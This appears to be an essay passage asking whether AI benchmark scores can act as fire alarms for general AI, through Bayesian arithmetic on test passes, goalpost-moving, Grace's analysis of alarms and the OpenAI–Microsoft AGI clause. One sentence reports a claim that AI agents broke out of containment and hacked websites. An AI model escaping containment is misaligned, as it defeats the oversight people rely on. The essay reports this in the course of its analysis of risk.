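Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more interested in what a score measures. In *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, Mitchell (2025) observed that models had beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggled with real tasks that require those abilities, and in ways people don't. She blames this partly on AI researchers' neglect of methods that psychologists developed to study babies and animals, which, like AI models, can't be trusted to explain how they got an answer.

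Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview that sets out six principles for better tests and draws a warning from Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions correctly by tapping his hoof, and his owner wasn't cheating. A psychologist eventually found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny involuntary movements by the questioner. He failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, so his score measured his skill at watching people.

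Researchers have tested models with fresh problems, changed numbers and irrelevant clauses. This kind of check would have exposed Hans, but only the irrelevant clauses gave the strongest models much trouble. Such checks can also reveal hidden ability. A paper by Mitchell and her colleagues, due to appear at the NeurIPS conference, is about distinguishing performance from competence. A model can be competent and still perform badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves.

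Mitchell's work is therefore a reason to distrust benchmark scores in both directions, but not a reason for calm. If nobody can measure what a machine can do, it may be able to do more or less than its scores suggest. The Yale Review subtitled her June essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs".

### The same reply every time

After AI succeeded at chess, Go, the Winograd schemas and a series of exams, people said each task had turned out not to need general intelligence. They may have been right each time. But someone who has misjudged five tasks in a row has learned that they can't tell which tasks need general intelligence, so they have little reason to be confident about the sixth.

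Critics also tended to raise their objections after seeing the result. Sanderson is an exception. He said what olympiad gold would mean while models were still far from winning it, so he deserves more credit than someone who said the same afterwards. He did this again with the Riemann hypothesis, saying before anyone had proved it that a proof connecting two known fields would reveal little about office work, because models already know many fields well. If a proof required a large body of new theory, though, he would be surprised if the ability to build that theory were limited to mathematics. His distinction gives people a way to judge the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November, though the proof's great length doesn't settle which kind it is.

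Several weaknesses that critics named have since disappeared or shrunk. By August 2026, the best model had stopped presenting false proofs on a test designed to elicit them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025 that, without scientific advances, a system built like o3 could not learn new skills from experience unless it was trained further. Sixteen months later, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. Patel used to ask why models that knew so much had never made a discovery by connecting two ideas. He thinks the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was such a discovery, and admits he is "totally moving the goalpost" by now wanting to see AI pose interesting problems or invent new concepts.

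Patel's new demand isn't unreasonable, because he did learn something from the old one. The same success can show both that a task was easier than it looked and that AI is stronger than people thought. Moving the goalposts means responding to each success by adjusting only the estimate of the task, instead of adjusting both estimates and being able to say what would change one's mind further.

Aaronson thinks most sceptics have been doing the latter, and calls it a "neverending shell game". He recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, or when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. By his account both have happened. But he is relying on his memory, and colleagues who never wrote down their conditions can deny having had any.

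The same month, Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, responded to OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in 88 hours. He objected that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more, so progress need not continue at this pace. That may be true, and at least later results can test this prediction.

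Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, was more cautious than he had been in 2025. He wrote that the system behind October's proofs might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software with no generality. OpenAI had not disclosed its method or how often the system failed, so he thought outsiders could conclude almost nothing.

### What are five passes worth?

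Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that general AI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose they also think models have a 90 percent chance of passing a given test within a few years if general AI is near, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. A pass is then 1.5 times as likely if general AI is near, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of about 27 percent.

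Starting from a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, five independent passes that each multiply the odds by 1.5 raise them to about 7.6 to 4, a probability of about 65 percent. But if all five tests detected the same thing, the last four passes added nothing and the probability is still 27 percent, as it was after the first. The table shows how much the probability depends on whether the tests are independent, starting from 20 percent each time.

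| A pass is likelier, if general AI is near, by a factor of | Five passes count as one | Five passes count as two | Five passes count as five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 89% |
| 3 | 43% | 69% | 98% |

Two people can therefore agree about every result, yet one can end up above 50 percent and the other below it. Most of the disagreement over benchmarks is about which row and column of this table to use.

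The five passes were not independent. Even someone who already knew whether general AI was near could have learned something about the GPQA result from the olympiad result, because the same reasoning models jumped ahead on both kinds of test at once. It seems fairer to count methods than tests. Training on huge amounts of text produced most of the gains on MMLU, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers produced much of the gains on GPQA, the contests and ARC-AGI. Learning a game while playing it may be a third advance. With a factor of 1.5 for each, two or three pieces of evidence give a probability of 36 to 46 percent.

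The factor is harder to settle. Adverse selection and filtering both make a pass likely even if general AI is far off, and if a pass was 90 percent likely in that case, the factor can't be more than about 1.1. Supporters of a high factor can point out that people routinely infer general intelligence from exam results. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a *Nature* comment that says we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". That is true, but the inference works for people because we have met so many of them and know which abilities go together. We have much less experience of this kind with machines.

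Failures are evidence too. Suppose models were 60 percent likely to fail at Epoch AI's own work if general AI is near, and 90 percent likely if it isn't. Their failure then multiplies the odds that it is near by two-thirds, which cancels the effect of one of the passes.

The arithmetic also shows how little a single result should matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) noticed that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They found this strange, although it favoured them, and asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product changed their view. The same question applies to the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026, since they relied heavily on one report.

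On these numbers, it was reasonable not to be alarmed by any one exam score, but it was a mistake to leave the probability unchanged after repeated passes. Even a low probability does not justify having no plan. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. He added that anyone who meant to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when.

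*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November debate that supports this. Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Both agreed that people need a sensible plan either way. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he said he expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed from 2027. If those things happen, he can keep his view without changing his standards, because he predicted them.

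### What exactly failed?

Some scores, such as the early gains on Humanity's Last Exam and o3-mini's FrontierMath score, were weak evidence, and people who weren't alarmed by them were right. Better tests would have helped in these cases.

In other cases the evidence was strong but people misread it, as when language models beat the Winograd schemas in 2019 and when Minerva exceeded forecasts on MATH in 2022. Another benchmark would not have helped, because people learned so little from the ones they had. They needed to ask what had produced the score and how much it should surprise them.

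Some people understood other evidence, such as what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal pace, but most people never shared that understanding. The wider public heard about the danger in other ways. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, names two triggers for September's alarm, a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Neither was a test score. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the public discussion of AI at least once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. People who have lived through several such waves may treat the next one as a false alarm.

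### Do people wait for alarms?

Grace doubts that the problem is a lack of alarms. In her reply to Yudkowsky, she looked for alarms in the history of other dangers and found hardly any. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition from their colleagues, until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the risks. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted bans on gases that damage the ozone layer, but the report existed only because some people were already worried enough to investigate. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, about as clear a signal as one could imagine, didn't end the war before a second bomb fell three days later.

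She also considered how a literal alarm gets people to leave. It wakes those who are asleep. In a school or dormitory, someone in authority has ordered everyone out, so leaving shows obedience rather than fear. Some people have decided beforehand to leave if it rings. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgment. Her example for AI was that "have you seen GPT-3 though?" is easier to say than "it seems to me that AI is scary".

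Benchmark scores have been useful in this last way. A person who worries about AI can cite a score without sounding timid, and this works even with a single listener. But Grace thought that if anything resembled a fire alarm, it would be a respected person's public warning. She gave Stephen Hawking as an example because he, unlike a program that wins at Go, took responsibility for judging the danger. The events of 2026 support her view, since Coxon's resignation and METR's report both put somebody's reputation for good judgment at risk.

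But her examples don't show that people can do without an alarm. Dangers may rarely come with one, and people may suffer as a result. She conceded that the usual process, in which evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment, isn't obviously adequate. She also noticed that a fear can become associated with one political side, after which half the people are embarrassed to express it and the other half are embarrassed not to. If that happened before a warning came, the warning would reach people who had already taken sides.

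Her most practical observation is that people build fire alarms, deciding long before a fire how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it sounds. A cautious rule is easier to write in advance, because the author doesn't look frightened. She suggested, not quite seriously, that alarms should sound in every building when GPT-7 appears, until the responsible authorities have checked the model.

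### What a score would need

People could build an alarm around a test score if they agreed in advance what the score would mean, where the threshold was and who would do what when a model reached it. Critics would also have to raise their objections before the result. Several of the best-known tests would have failed as alarms because nobody had settled such details:

- Suppose a group had promised in 2024 to act once a model scored 60 percent on FrontierMath's first three tiers. A model that solved every sound problem could have missed that threshold because of the faulty ones.
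- A threshold of 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have caused a dispute in September, when GPT-6 Astra passed it with one harness and fell well short with the other.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, models reached 50 percent by the end of 2025 with tools but not without them.

Benchmark makers can fix problems like these. In Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on the subject, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

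A harder choice is between an early alarm and a convincing one. Suppose models would pass a test half the time if general AI is near, and only 5 percent of the time if it isn't. A pass multiplies the odds by ten. It would raise a 20 percent probability to 71 percent, more than five independent passes on tests that each multiply the odds by 1.5. But models would fail the test half the time even when general AI was near, and by the time they passed such a difficult test, there would probably be little time left to act. Makers of smoke detectors can choose an early alarm because leaving a building takes only a few minutes. Stopping the development of AI would be far more disruptive, so people would want better evidence first.

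Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests dropping the term AGI and instead naming the specific milestone that would change things and saying why. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of much the same thing, though they doubt it would change the world as quickly. Automated AI research is a better candidate for an alarm than an exam score because people who disagree about so much want to watch for it.

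At least one company tied a consequence to the arrival of general AI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained an "AGI clause" from 2019. The original clause allowed OpenAI's board to declare that the company had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology. The clause specified who would decide and what would follow, which benchmark makers almost never do.

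However, the clause set no threshold that an outsider could check. OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the whole economy, not a test result. The board's own company also had a large financial interest in the answer, so the public would have learned little about AI from a declaration. And the parties could rewrite the agreement whenever they both wished. On 27 April 2026, they replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032. A little over four months later, OpenAI's president announced the start of an "AGI era", but by then the announcement had no effect on the contract.
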